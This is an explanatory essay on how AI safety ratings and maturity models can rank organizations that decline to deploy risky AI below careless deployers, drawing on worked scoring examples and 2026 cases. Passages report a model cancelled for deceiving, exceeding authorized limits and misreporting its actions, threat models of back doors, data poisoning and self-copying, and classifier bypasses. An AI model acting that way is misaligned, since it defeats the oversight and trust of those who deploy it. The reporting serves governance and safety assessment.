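# Scoring rules that penalize organizations for declining to deploy risky AI capabilities

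## How a rating can place restraint below careless deployment

To rate organizations, a rater picks criteria, collects evidence, awards points or grades, and combines them into one published result that outsiders can use to compare performance. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel) traces the origins of Dun & Bradstreet's company ratings to 1851. Ratings of AI companies are much newer. They cover matters such as how openly a developer documents its models, how it tests them for dangerous abilities, and whether its staff can safely report a concern.

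Many criteria concern how an organization controls a risky capability. A rater may ask, for instance, who approves the actions of the organization's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending payments with little supervision. An organization that has decided not to run agents has no approvals to show. If the rater gives it a zero, it can rank below a competitor that runs agents and has neglected most of the safeguards.

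Abstention means declining to deploy a capability that an organization could deploy, or switching it off. Immature deployment means using the capability without safeguards that are adequate by the rating's own standard. A scoring rule can rank abstention below immature deployment even if the rater doesn't intend it.

### The parts of a rating and the people who use it

A rating is made up of items, or indicators, each of which is one scored question or criterion. The rater gives each item a weight, which may be the same for all of them, and adds or averages the weighted scores. For example, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, covers nine AI companies with 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts give letter grades by domain and decide how much each indicator in a domain should count.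 The institute averages the experts' grades into a domain score, then averages the six domain scores. The four indicators on existential safety therefore count for as much together as the ten on information sharing.

A rater can then divide the scale into levels. The institute converts its averages to letter grades, which in July 2026 ranged from a C+ for Anthropic (2.66 out of 4.3) to an F for Mistral (0.33). Other raters use a maturity model, in which they describe each level in words and assign each organization or product to one. Some add a gate, a requirement that caps the overall result of any organization that fails it.

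Conditional items and applicability rules also affect the scores of organizations that decline to deploy a capability. A conditional item, such as one about approving an AI agent's payments, makes sense only if the organization uses a certain capability. An applicability rule specifies when an item applies and what score the rater should record when it does not.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), itself a scorecard, describes a method common to the quantitative assessments of AI companies. Their makers choose a source of indicators, a way of setting scores, and a theory of how publishing the results will improve conduct. All of them see little of what happens inside the companies. This is a particular problem for scoring abstention, because a decision not to launch a product may never become public the way a launch does.

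Buyers use the results to question suppliers, and lawmakers draw on them too. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told its business readers that the grades raise questions about vendor governance but do not certify how safely a model performs in production. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that policymakers used the index's first edition for the transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act, though this is the index team's own account of its influence.

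Investors are perhaps the most organized users of these ratings. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes a coalition of 64 investors, managing $11.3 trillion, who press technology companies for better AI policies. Their main source of data is the alliance's benchmark of 200 companies. The press reports the grades to the public, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) did with the July results. The rated companies also read their own scores. Wan and colleagues say that some developers set up internal processes just to respond to the index.

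### Two organizations and twenty items

Suppose a rubric has twenty yes-or-no items worth one point each. Ten are general, such as whether the organization trains its staff or keeps a log of incidents. The other ten concern AI agents, such as whether a person approves payments and whether someone can shut an agent down. Organization A meets eight of the general items and uses no agents. Organization B meets the same eight, uses agents, and meets four of the ten agent items, so it lacks six of the safeguards the rubric lists.

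The ranking depends on how the rater treats A's ten blank answers. The rater can score each one as zero, exclude the items as not applicable, leaving them out of both the points earned and the points available, or count them as met and give A full points.

| Treatment of the agent items for A | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for each | 8 of 20 = 40% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Exclusion | 8 of 10 = 80% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
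| Counting as met | 18 of 20 = 90% | 12 of 20 = 60% |

Neither A nor B changed its behavior across the three cases. One line in the scoring manual changes A's score by fifty percentage points and reverses the ranking.

How well B must control its agents to overtake A depends on the rule. If the rater scores A's agent items as zeros, B needs to meet only one agent item to lead, with 9 of 20 (45%) against A's 40%. If the rater excludes those items, A scores 80%, so B ties by meeting eight agent items and leads by meeting nine, which gives it 17 of 20 (85%). More generally, under exclusion B leads only if it meets a larger share of the agent items than of the general ones. If the rater counts A's agent items as met, A scores 90%, and B can only tie, by meeting all ten agent items for a total of 18 of 20. The drawback of this last rule is that an organization that runs agents with every safeguard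 in place scores no higher than one that never ran them.

Giving the agent items less weight does not fix the zero rule. If each counts for half a point, A scores 8 of 15 (53%) and B scores 10 of 15 (67%), so the gap narrows but the careless deployer still leads. A gate can also fail. Suppose that, under the original weights, the rater caps any organization at 50% if its agents can spend money without approval. If B fails that test, it drops from 60% to 50% and remains ten points above A.

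The zero rule's penalty also grows as the rater adds agent items. If the rater adds ten more because agents have become common, and B meets four of those too, B's score falls to 16 of 30, or 53%. A's falls to 8 of 30, or about 27%, even though its conduct hasn't changed.

A gets the same score as an organization that has never thought about agents, whichever rule the rater picks, because both leave the same ten blanks.

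### Four places where the penalty enters

The twenty-item rubric illustrates one source of the penalty, which is how inapplicable items are scored. Recording "not applicable" as "not met" can by itself place an organization that declines to deploy a risky capability below one that deploys it carelessly.

Raters can also penalize restraint when they choose which companies to rate. The Future of Life Institute concentrates on companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that did so in the past and still invest in deploying new ones. A developer that built such a model but had never released one could therefore receive no grade.

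The wording of a maturity model's levels can also penalize restraint. If the top level describes agents acting on their own across the whole business, an organization without agents can't reach it, however good its reasons for not deploying them.

Finally, a buyer may demand a use that the supplier has declined to allow. The institute says that Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

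Real cases are less clear-cut than organization A. Nintendo avoids putting new generative AI tools into its game design and says so publicly, citing privacy and intellectual property among its reasons. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that the company has no standalone AI policy and no notable disclosures on the subject. This is only partly a penalty for restraint. The investors ask companies for principles that cover buying AI as well as building it, and Nintendo could publish a page stating what it will not use and why. An item on principles therefore arguably applies to a company that abstains, unlike an item on testing a generative model before release.

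### Why a low rank matters, and how companies respond to scores

A low rank could hurt an abstaining organization in several ways. A buyer who requires a minimum score of 50% would reject A and accept B. The organization's reputation could also suffer. A summary from the Future of Life Institute gives "reputational pressure" as a purpose of its index, on the reasoning that competition may otherwise reward profits over safety. Inside the organization, whoever is responsible for the score has a reason to argue for switching the agents on. These effects are plausible inferences from incentives, not measured effects of ratings on abstainers. The Pentagon case doesn't provide such a measurement, because Anthropic lost the contract over the buyer's own demand and no rating was involved.

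Researchers have measured whether companies react to being scored at all. The most direct evidence from AI concerns disclosure. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked 19 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run) to report against 100 indicators of openness, and 14 did. The average score was 58 out of 100, up from 37 six months earlier. Developers released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score.

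That is a real response, though its cause is less clear. In the first round the researchers searched for public information themselves, and in the second they let companies fill in the gaps. Bommasani and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult" to establish why a company changes its behavior. If an earlier public score had driven the improvement, the eight developers with one should have been well ahead of the six newcomers, but they were ahead by only one point. The comparison is rough, since four of the six newcomers release their models' weights openly and such developers tend to score higher. Still, it suggests that much of the gain came from sending companies a form and promising to publish their answers. Customers had some influence too, since several developers said they participated after buyers had asked about transparency.

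The largest share of the new information concerned data labor, the paid human work that goes into training data, and came largely from companies stating that they used none. These statements were a large part of why scores in that area rose from 17% to 50%. So companies will declare that they don't do something when a rater asks and a plain statement earns points.

The improvement did not last. Wan and colleagues report an average of about 40 for 2025, though the scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter. Companies can stop cooperating with a rating they dislike. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%, a comparison the scoring changes do not affect.

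In the 2025 results, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies try to stay out of the lowest places and have little reason to aim for the highest. That is a guess based on five companies, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by members of the same team, puts more weight on each company's own priorities than on industry-wide incentives. If the guess is right, the zero rule tends to put abstainers in the part of the ranking that companies most want to avoid.

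An older audit of face-analysis software provides firmer evidence that publicity changes products. Researchers had publicly named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii for systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found that all three released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for that group. Including these two makes the design stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, although two companies are a very small control group. The named companies also only had to improve products already on sale, not decide whether to sell them.

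Scores seem to have more effect when someone with leverage uses them. In 2020 the World Benchmarking Alliance found that 14 of 100 technology companies had published AI principles, and a year later the count was 15. An investor coalition formed in early 2022, and by early 2023 the count was 30. Of the 44 companies that the coalition first approached, 19 published principles within a year and a half. The alliance rightly describes this as a correlation, since generative AI became front-page news in the same period. A few companies confirmed privately that investor pressure had prompted or hastened their decision, though principles are about the easiest thing for a company to publish.

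Cost matters outside AI too. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used a social rating agency's expansion of its coverage to compare the later environmental performance of several hundred American firms. Firms with poor ratings went on to cut toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015). The working paper adds that the poorly rated firms that could improve at low cost did so the most.

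Under the zero rule, organization A has a poor score and two easy ways to raise it. It could meet the two general items it still lacks, for ten points, or it could switch on a single agent and satisfy the easiest items on the agent list, which are worth five points each, up to fifty. A polluter that takes the easy route to a better rating emits less, but an organization that has held back its agents may end up running one it had judged unsafe. None of these studies tracked a decision to deploy something a company had been holding back, so it is unknown whether organizations actually do this.

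A good score can also discourage the behavior it rewards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) reports that many companies gave less to charity after a rater labeled them generous more than three decades ago. The researchers attribute this to managers expecting investors to see the label as a sign of overspending on philanthropy, and financial analysts and institutional investors did eventually penalize favorably rated firms. Abstention also costs money, in forgone revenue or efficiency. A rater who raises A from 40% to 90% removes one reason to deploy, but may also draw shareholders' attention to that cost.

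## Deciding what counts as declining to deploy, and what proves it

Organization A, the hypothetical company that runs no AI agents, gives its rater ten blank answers. Before choosing how to score them, the rater has to find out why they are blank. A may have decided against using agents, may never have discussed them, or may be waiting for next year's budget.

An organization abstains only if it could deploy a capability and decides not to. These conditions are fairly easy to apply to a company that buys its AI, but harder to apply to a developer, which can keep a model from the public while its own engineers use it all day. Whether such a model is "deployed" depends on which users the rater has in mind, so the rater should record who has access to what instead of a single yes or no.

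| Situation | Risks avoided | Risks that remain | Is it abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never built, though the organization could have | All risks from a model of its own, including theft | Risks from other companies' models, including any it buys | Yes, if it can show a decision |
| Built and withheld from everyone | Misuse by customers; accidents in everyday use | Theft; misbehavior during training and testing | Yes |
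| Used internally but not sold | Misuse by customers | Theft; misbehavior with access to the company's own systems | Only toward outsiders |
| Released to selected users only | Misuse by the general public | All the risks of internal use, plus misuse or leaks through the selected users | Only toward everyone else |
| Released with the risky ability removed | Misuse of that ability, as far as the removal works | Whatever ability is left; ways around the restriction | For that ability, as far as tests confirm it |
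| Delayed | Risks from outside use, until the release | Theft and internal misbehavior now; the rest after release | Yes, until the release |
| Switched off after release | Further harm from use | Harm already done; copies that others hold | Yes, if the organization chose it |
| Absent for lack of means | The same as if never built | The organization may deploy as soon as it can afford to | No |

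One model can occupy several of these rows at once, and it can move between them within weeks.

### Withheld models at work inside the company

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, says that Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a software's makers don't yet know about. The model found such flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers could use this ability as readily as defenders, so Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners for defensive work.

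*Claude Mythos*, a blog commentary by thezvi, names only GPT-2 as a precedent for Anthropic's decision to hold back its model. OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, at first because it didn't know what effects the model would have. Anthropic had a more specific reason, since it had watched its model break into software.

By then Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for six weeks. The company allowed widespread internal use on February 24, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated April 7, describes heavy use for coding and data generation, often as an autonomous agent. The company examined six ways the model could cause serious harm from the inside, such as hiding a back door in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company. It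 concluded that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved, although the model had no permission to manage access controls.

Anthropic left risks from outside use out of this assessment because it had not released Mythos Preview generally. Withholding the model therefore did reduce risk, but only the risk from outside use. To contain the remaining risks, the company relied on monitoring, security, and its evidence that the model was unlikely to attempt harmful actions. It rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. This is a company's assessment of itself in a partly redacted document, though a fairly candid one. Anthropic reports that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model, and that this standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. A rater who marked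 Mythos Preview "not deployed" and skipped the items on internal monitoring would miss weaknesses that the company itself admits.

OpenAI takes a similar view of internal risk. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety update on the GPT-6 Astra model, distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm by a model that takes unauthorized actions, and treats the second as a risk during internal development as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a real case in which one of the two models involved in a breach of Hugging Face, another AI company, was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

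Giving selected outsiders access adds a risk of leaks. Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says a group of unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of the company's habits. They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, and nobody is reported to have copied the model itself, which would have been far worse. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The restriction therefore depended on the vendor's security.

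Selective access has also become a normal way to sell. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's commentary, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most capable cybersecurity configurations for vetted users. On the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later model in the same line, there is a price list, and security teams can apply for the advanced cyber capabilities. That is a product with an eligibility test. A rater should treat it as deployed to the people who pass, and ask how the company vets them. (A supplier can also refuse certain uses to customers it has already accepted, as Anthropic did with the military, and that is a separate matter from who gets access.)

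### When the public gets a restricted version

On June 9, nine weeks after the risk update, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stresses how quickly the company moved from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. But Anthropic reversed only part of its earlier decision. It released the general abilities of a Mythos-class model while still restricting the hacking ability that had kept Mythos Preview off the market. According to the launch announcement, Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to selected defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. They pass such requests to an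 older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

A developer can also hold an ability back during training. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic did this to some extent with Claude Opus 4.7, which it sold to the public while withholding Mythos Preview. A thief who copied a model without the ability would have to train it in, whereas copying Fable 5 without the classifiers that run alongside it would give the thief the full ability.

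Developers shouldn't get credit for either method on their word alone. The useful evidence is a pair of scores on the same test, one with the restriction and one without. Anthropic published something close to this for Fable 5. With the classifiers blocking responses, the model made no progress on offensive hacking tasks that Mythos-class models are good at. But nobody in that test tried to get around the classifiers. When Anthropic paid outsiders to try, they spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior. The UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short trial.

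Amazon researchers found a narrower bypass almost immediately. They prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, into showing how to exploit one. The US government had learned of this by June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responds that much weaker models could do the same and that a new classifier now blocks the method in over 99% of cases. Both points count in Anthropic's favor, but a rater should still record the ability as "restricted, with known partial bypasses" rather than absent.

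Readers can easily mistake safeguard scores for ability scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in its jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the configuration that approved defenders get, the same model scored 100% on a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws. Someone who read only the refusal rate would conclude that the danger had shrunk, although the model's underlying ability had grown considerably.

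The evidence should also include the previous model's score. Suppose a developer removes material from training, and its new model's score on a hacking test falls from 80% to 60%. If the previous model scored 30%, the public still gets a model that scores twice as high as the last one. The removal was worth doing, but it would be odd to call the result abstention.

### Delays, cancellations and shutdowns

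OpenAI briefly delayed GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which the company's rules require stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached that level and that the new safeguards were good enough. It released Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, with wider access due within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The delay lasted 27 days from the public warning, so an annual rating could have missed it or recorded it just as it ended.

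The delay affected training as well as the sale of a product. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and restarted one large training run only on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. Postponing only a launch leaves all the risks of building and using the model within the company. Pausing training lowers those risks too, so a rater should check exactly which activities stopped.

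Later that September OpenAI cancelled a launch outright. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorized limits and one of accurately reporting what it had done.

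Raters are unlikely to see a much clearer case of abstention. The model existed and the company had planned to launch it, but dropped the plan because of test results. Customers who would have given the model access to their files and accounts avoided an agent that was more likely to overstep and then misreport what it had done.

The situation inside OpenAI depends on whether staff keep using the model. Ray reports Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe during internal work as well as after release. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, along with encryption of saved copies and monitoring of everything a model does, including its written reasoning. A rater could therefore ask OpenAI whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed the internal evaluation and, if so, who uses it and for what. The rater should also consider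 that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation after The Wall Street Journal had reported it earlier the same day, and that a cancellation no reporter heard about might have left no public trace.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 after release, but not by choice. On June 12 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1, after the government had lifted the controls. The public could not misuse the model for those 19 days, but Anthropic deserves neither blame nor credit for restraint, because it was obeying an order. Separately, the company had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans on June 23 and charge for it by use until it had enough computing capacity. An ordinary subscriber could therefore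 have lacked access to a Mythos-class model in 2026 because of fear of cyberattacks, a government order or a shortage of computing capacity, and the model's absence would have looked much the same to the subscriber each time.

### Organizations that never had the capability

A developer that never builds a dangerous model avoids more risk than one that builds it and locks it away, because there is no model to steal or to misbehave in testing. But it also has less evidence of its decision. To distinguish it from a firm that couldn't afford the project, a rater would look for a document in which it turned the project down and for signs that it had the means, such as comparable models, staff and computing budget.

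A company without a frontier model may plausibly lack the means to build one, since few companies can. That explanation is much less plausible for AI agents, which almost any organization can buy. An employer without the staff to supervise agents properly can still deploy one with poor supervision. If it declines because it can't supervise the agent properly, it has chosen to avoid immature deployment, and a rater should not attribute the decision to lack of means.

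If a hospital bans AI agents on its network and the ban works, no agent can alter a patient's record or pay an invoice. But a doctor may still run an agent on a personal phone and paste in clinical notes. The company that supplies the scheduling software may add an agent in a routine update, and the hospital may not notice for months. Attackers can also use agents against the hospital despite the ban. The rules for personal devices, suppliers and cybersecurity therefore still apply to the hospital, but a question about who approves its agents' payments does not.

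The hospital also has to enforce the ban, not just state it in the staff handbook. The quickest check is probably to sit at an ordinary workstation and try to install an agent or connect one to a hospital account. A second check is to read the list of exceptions, because the information technology department may well have exempted itself.

### The evidence a rater can ask for

A rater needs evidence that the organization decided not to deploy and that it follows this decision in practice. The same categories of evidence apply to an organization that bans agents and a developer that withholds a model, but the documents differ.

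| Evidence | From a hospital that bans agents | From a developer that withholds a model |
|---|---|---|
| Dated decision with reasons | Minutes that name the risks, such as altered records | A release decision that cites the test results behind it |
| Conditions for reversing it | The safeguards the hospital would want first | The safeguards or test scores that would permit release |
| Named owner | The manager who can grant exceptions | The executive who can authorize a release |
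| Technical enforcement | Blocking settings, the exceptions list, a live test | Access logs, protection of saved copies, checks on vendors |
| Disclosure of internal use | Pilot projects and agents inside suppliers' software | Who uses the model, on which systems, with what permissions |
| Expiry date of the finding | A year, or sooner if new software brings agents in | A few months, or sooner if access changes |

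The date of a decision matters because a statement of restraint is easy to produce, as were the developers' answers on data labor. A company could write its "decision" about agents in the week the questionnaire arrives. A decision that predates the questionnaire and gives reasons specific to the organization is harder to fake. Technical settings have the opposite weakness, because a feature blocked without a policy may have been blocked by accident. A US defense rule also requires a policy behind a disabled capability. A written decision and a technical setting together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

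By this list, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026 was well documented, with some gaps. Anthropic published its reasons and described its internal use of the model at length. Its condition for reversing the decision was vaguer. The company said it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse, which leaves open how strong they must be and who decides. It was also unclear who owned the decision. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, a designated officer makes the final determination about a model's risk. But according to a footnote in the system card, the decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from that policy. A rater would have to ask who could reverse the decision, and whether that person had to consult anyone.

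The case also shows why a finding should expire. A rater who recorded in April that the public had no access to a Mythos-class model, and let the finding stand for a year, would have been wrong from June 9 onward. The finding should name the capability and the group who lack it, for example "unfiltered hacking ability at the level of Mythos Preview, withheld from the general public," because a finding tied to the name "Mythos Preview" would have remained literally true after Fable 5 went on sale. It should lapse when either the capability or the group changes. Developers could agree to notify the rater of such changes, which would work better than a fixed expiry date for companies that release models every few weeks.

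Some of this evidence is sensitive. A developer has good reason not to publish its access logs, and a hospital shouldn't advertise what its network blocks. A rater can view the material in confidence or accept an independent auditor's confirmation. If the organization offers neither, the rater should record "could not be assessed," because crediting an unproven abstention would reward organizations for withholding evidence.

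### Whether the motive matters

Companies hold products back for many reasons, and no rater can see which one was decisive. Anthropic priced Fable 5 at less than half of what it had charged for Mythos Preview and still had to ration it, so a skeptic might suspect that Mythos Preview was too expensive to offer widely. A skeptic might also suspect that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons, since an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI already had a better-behaved model on sale. Announcing that a model is too powerful to release also has some advertising value.

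A rating can score the actual state of deployment, regardless of the company's motives. If members of the public cannot use Mythos Preview to attack a hospital, the hospital is equally safe from that attack whether Anthropic was worried about hackers or short of chips. The rater can check who has access, what the restriction blocks and what happens inside the company without knowing what the executives were thinking. Raters already treat other safeguards this way. They don't consider whether a company installed its incident log out of conscience or because an insurer insisted.

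That reply is sound when the rater only wants to know which risks exist and which items apply. It is weaker when the rater wants to award points for restraint, because an organization that couldn't afford to deploy looks the same as one that chose not to. Evidence of a decision mostly solves this problem, because a decision is a recorded event, and a rater can verify that it took place without believing the reasons given for it.

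Motive also affects how long an abstention will last. A company that is short of chips will release its model when the chips arrive, whether or not the safeguards are ready. Written conditions for reversal help a rater judge motive, because the rater can later compare them with what the company did. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 fits its stated condition, because the new classifiers arrived with it, but it fits the skeptic's explanation equally well, because the price fell at the same time. Mythos 5 is more informative because it has the same underlying model and price as Fable 5, yet only Fable 5, which has the full set of filters, went to the public. Cost can't explain that difference, which leaves the cyber and biological risks themselves or worry about how the government would react to them.

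## Maturity models that make more autonomy the higher level

Suppose the hospital that bans AI agents can show a rater dated minutes, blocking settings that work, and a named manager who controls exceptions. A rater who uses a maturity model picks the level whose description fits the hospital, and may have no blank items to score. In several AI maturity models, the upper levels describe organizations that use more agents and give them more freedom, so the hospital stays near the bottom however carefully it made its decision.

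### How a staged model assigns a level

To reach Level 3 of a staged model, an organization normally has to satisfy Levels 1 and 2 as well, so one missing practice can keep it at a lower level even if it does everything else well. Some makers publish a single level for the whole organization, while others publish a separate level for each area, such as staff training or security.

A company's rating on a maturity model depends on how the model's maker defines maturity. For example, a rater might place a company whose AI agents prepare invoices for payment on either of two maturity scales.

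| Level | Ladder of control | Ladder of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents' payments go out without a check | Clerks pay every invoice by hand |
| 2 | A clerk approves each payment | Agents prepare payments and clerks approve them |
| 3 | A clerk approves each payment, and the company logs its agents' actions and has tested the off switch | Agents pay invoices on their own |

If the company has clerks, logs and a tested off switch, it is at Level 3 for control and Level 2 for adoption. It can reach a higher adoption level only by no longer requiring the clerks' approval, which lowers it to Level 1 for control.

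### Microsoft's path to the agent-first enterprise

Microsoft, which sells tools for building agents, publishes the *Agentic AI adoption maturity model* to help customers adopt them. The model sets out five levels, numbered 100 to 500, for each of five pillars: AI strategy, business strategy, governance and security, technology and data, and organization and culture. Microsoft based the levels on the Capability Maturity Model, an older scheme widely used in software development, and names the first three "Initial," "Repeatable" and "Defined." Those names suggest that an organization moves up by working more consistently, which a hospital could do while refusing to use agents. But the level descriptions also require more use of agents. For business strategy, Level 100 includes "human-only workflows," and at Level 500 the organization "operates as an agent-first enterprise."

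In Microsoft's *Pillar 2*, which covers business strategy, agents support some steps of a task at Level 200. At Level 300 they help carry out the work while people concentrate on judgment and exceptions. By Level 500 the agents handle exceptions too, with "high agent autonomy" under sophisticated human oversight. The invoice company, whose clerks approve every payment, would probably land between 200 and 300. Better logs wouldn't raise its level, because the higher levels require more agent autonomy.

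The hospital does worse. It gets Level 100 for business strategy, since people do all the work. For organization and culture, it doesn't quite fit even the lowest level, which Microsoft's *Pillar 5* describes as AI adoption "only in isolated experiments or pilots." To move up from there, Microsoft advises finding an executive sponsor, spreading an "agent-first" narrative and encouraging staff to explore its Copilot assistant. The hospital can't follow much of that advice without abandoning its ban.

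The hospital has a better case on governance. Microsoft's *Pillar 3* describes a Level 100 organization as one with no AI-specific standards, whose agents operate "without formal oversight." The hospital is ahead of that because it enforces a ban, which is an AI-specific standard. Level 300 calls for documented and enforced practices, monitoring and a central registry of agents, and a generous assessor might accept an empty registry. At Level 400 a council monitors how agents behave, and at Level 500 the organization runs its agents as "tiered digital services." The hospital can't show either because it has no agents, and Microsoft has no rule for requirements that don't apply.

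If the pillar scores were averaged into a single score, the hospital would get 180 if it had 300 for governance, 300 for technology and 100 for each of the other pillars. A company that had deployed agents across its business with no oversight would get 260 if it had 100 for governance and 300 for every other pillar. Using the lowest pillar score instead of the average would give both organizations 100, so a rater couldn't distinguish abstention from immature deployment.

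In *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model*, Microsoft tells customers to use the model as a planning tool, not a scorecard, and not to create a single overall score, because one number could hide critical gaps. Microsoft has not followed this good advice everywhere. The maturity model aligns with its Agent Readiness Framework, and in agent readiness material based on a September 2025 survey, Microsoft combines five parameters into an "Overall Agent Readiness Score." The capabilities behind that score include AI safeguards and compliance monitoring, but also an "agent-led strategy" and an "innovation culture." If the five parameters count equally, an organization with nothing for security and governance and full marks on the other four gets 80%, while one with full marks only for security and governance gets 20%.

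Microsoft's discussion of shutdowns is more balanced than its maturity levels. Under governance, it lists shutting down all agents and returning to manual work among the consequences of neglecting responsible AI, apparently meaning a panicked response to an incident nobody prepared for. But it also has an operations lead decide when to pause or retire agents, and it expects companies at the higher levels to retire agents that perform badly. It has no level for a company that reviews its agents one by one and retires them all.

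### Autonomy ladders with governance in the title

Microsoft calls its model an adoption model, but *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) presents its maturity model as a way to measure progress in governance. It then describes that progress as a move from isolated tools to "coordinated, autonomous multi-agent ecosystems." Level 2 adds controls, in the form of shared access rules and logging. At Level 4, a central orchestrator (software that directs the other agents) prioritizes tasks and resolves conflicts. Oversight and safety constraints still apply at Level 4, but a hospital with excellent logs and no orchestrator hasn't reached it. A hospital with no agents would be at the bottom, and a regulator who relied on the title could conclude that its AI governance was poor.

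Microsoft's marketing also equates greater agent autonomy with greater maturity. *The agentic future* describes "AI maturity" as a progression in which people first work with an assistant, then in teams with agents, and finally lead agents that do core work with relative autonomy. *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* presents a similar progression as an AI maturity model. A reader seeking advice on protecting an organization could easily assume that the later stages are better protected.

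The accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars goes furthest. The top level in its *Building enterprise ready AI from automation to autonomy* (2025) is "Full Autonomy," in which AI works through complex and unpredictable situations with little or no human intervention. By definition, a company that insists on human approval can't reach this level. The same description says that governance "evolves to manage GenAI and agentic AI at scale," so a single rating covers both extensive autonomy and governance that can cope with it, though an organization can easily have the first without the second. Forvis Mazars does call its top two levels "more aspirational than realistic," so it wasn't telling clients to get there at once.

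*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) comes much closer to measuring control. Its Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model has five levels and 12 governance domains, and it targets "agent sprawl": duplicate agents, unapproved agents, agents that no longer have an owner, permissions that gradually expand, and unmonitored chains of delegation. A hospital with a working ban has almost none of these problems, and its main worry would be agents that staff run without permission.

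The evidence for the model comes from 750 runs of a simulation, covering five business scenarios at each of the five levels. Simulated organizations at Levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at Level 1 and completed 32.6% more tasks effectively. The gaps between levels exceeded two standard deviations. But whoever builds such a simulation decides how strongly governance affects incidents, so the results follow at least partly from those assumptions, and no data from real companies supports them.

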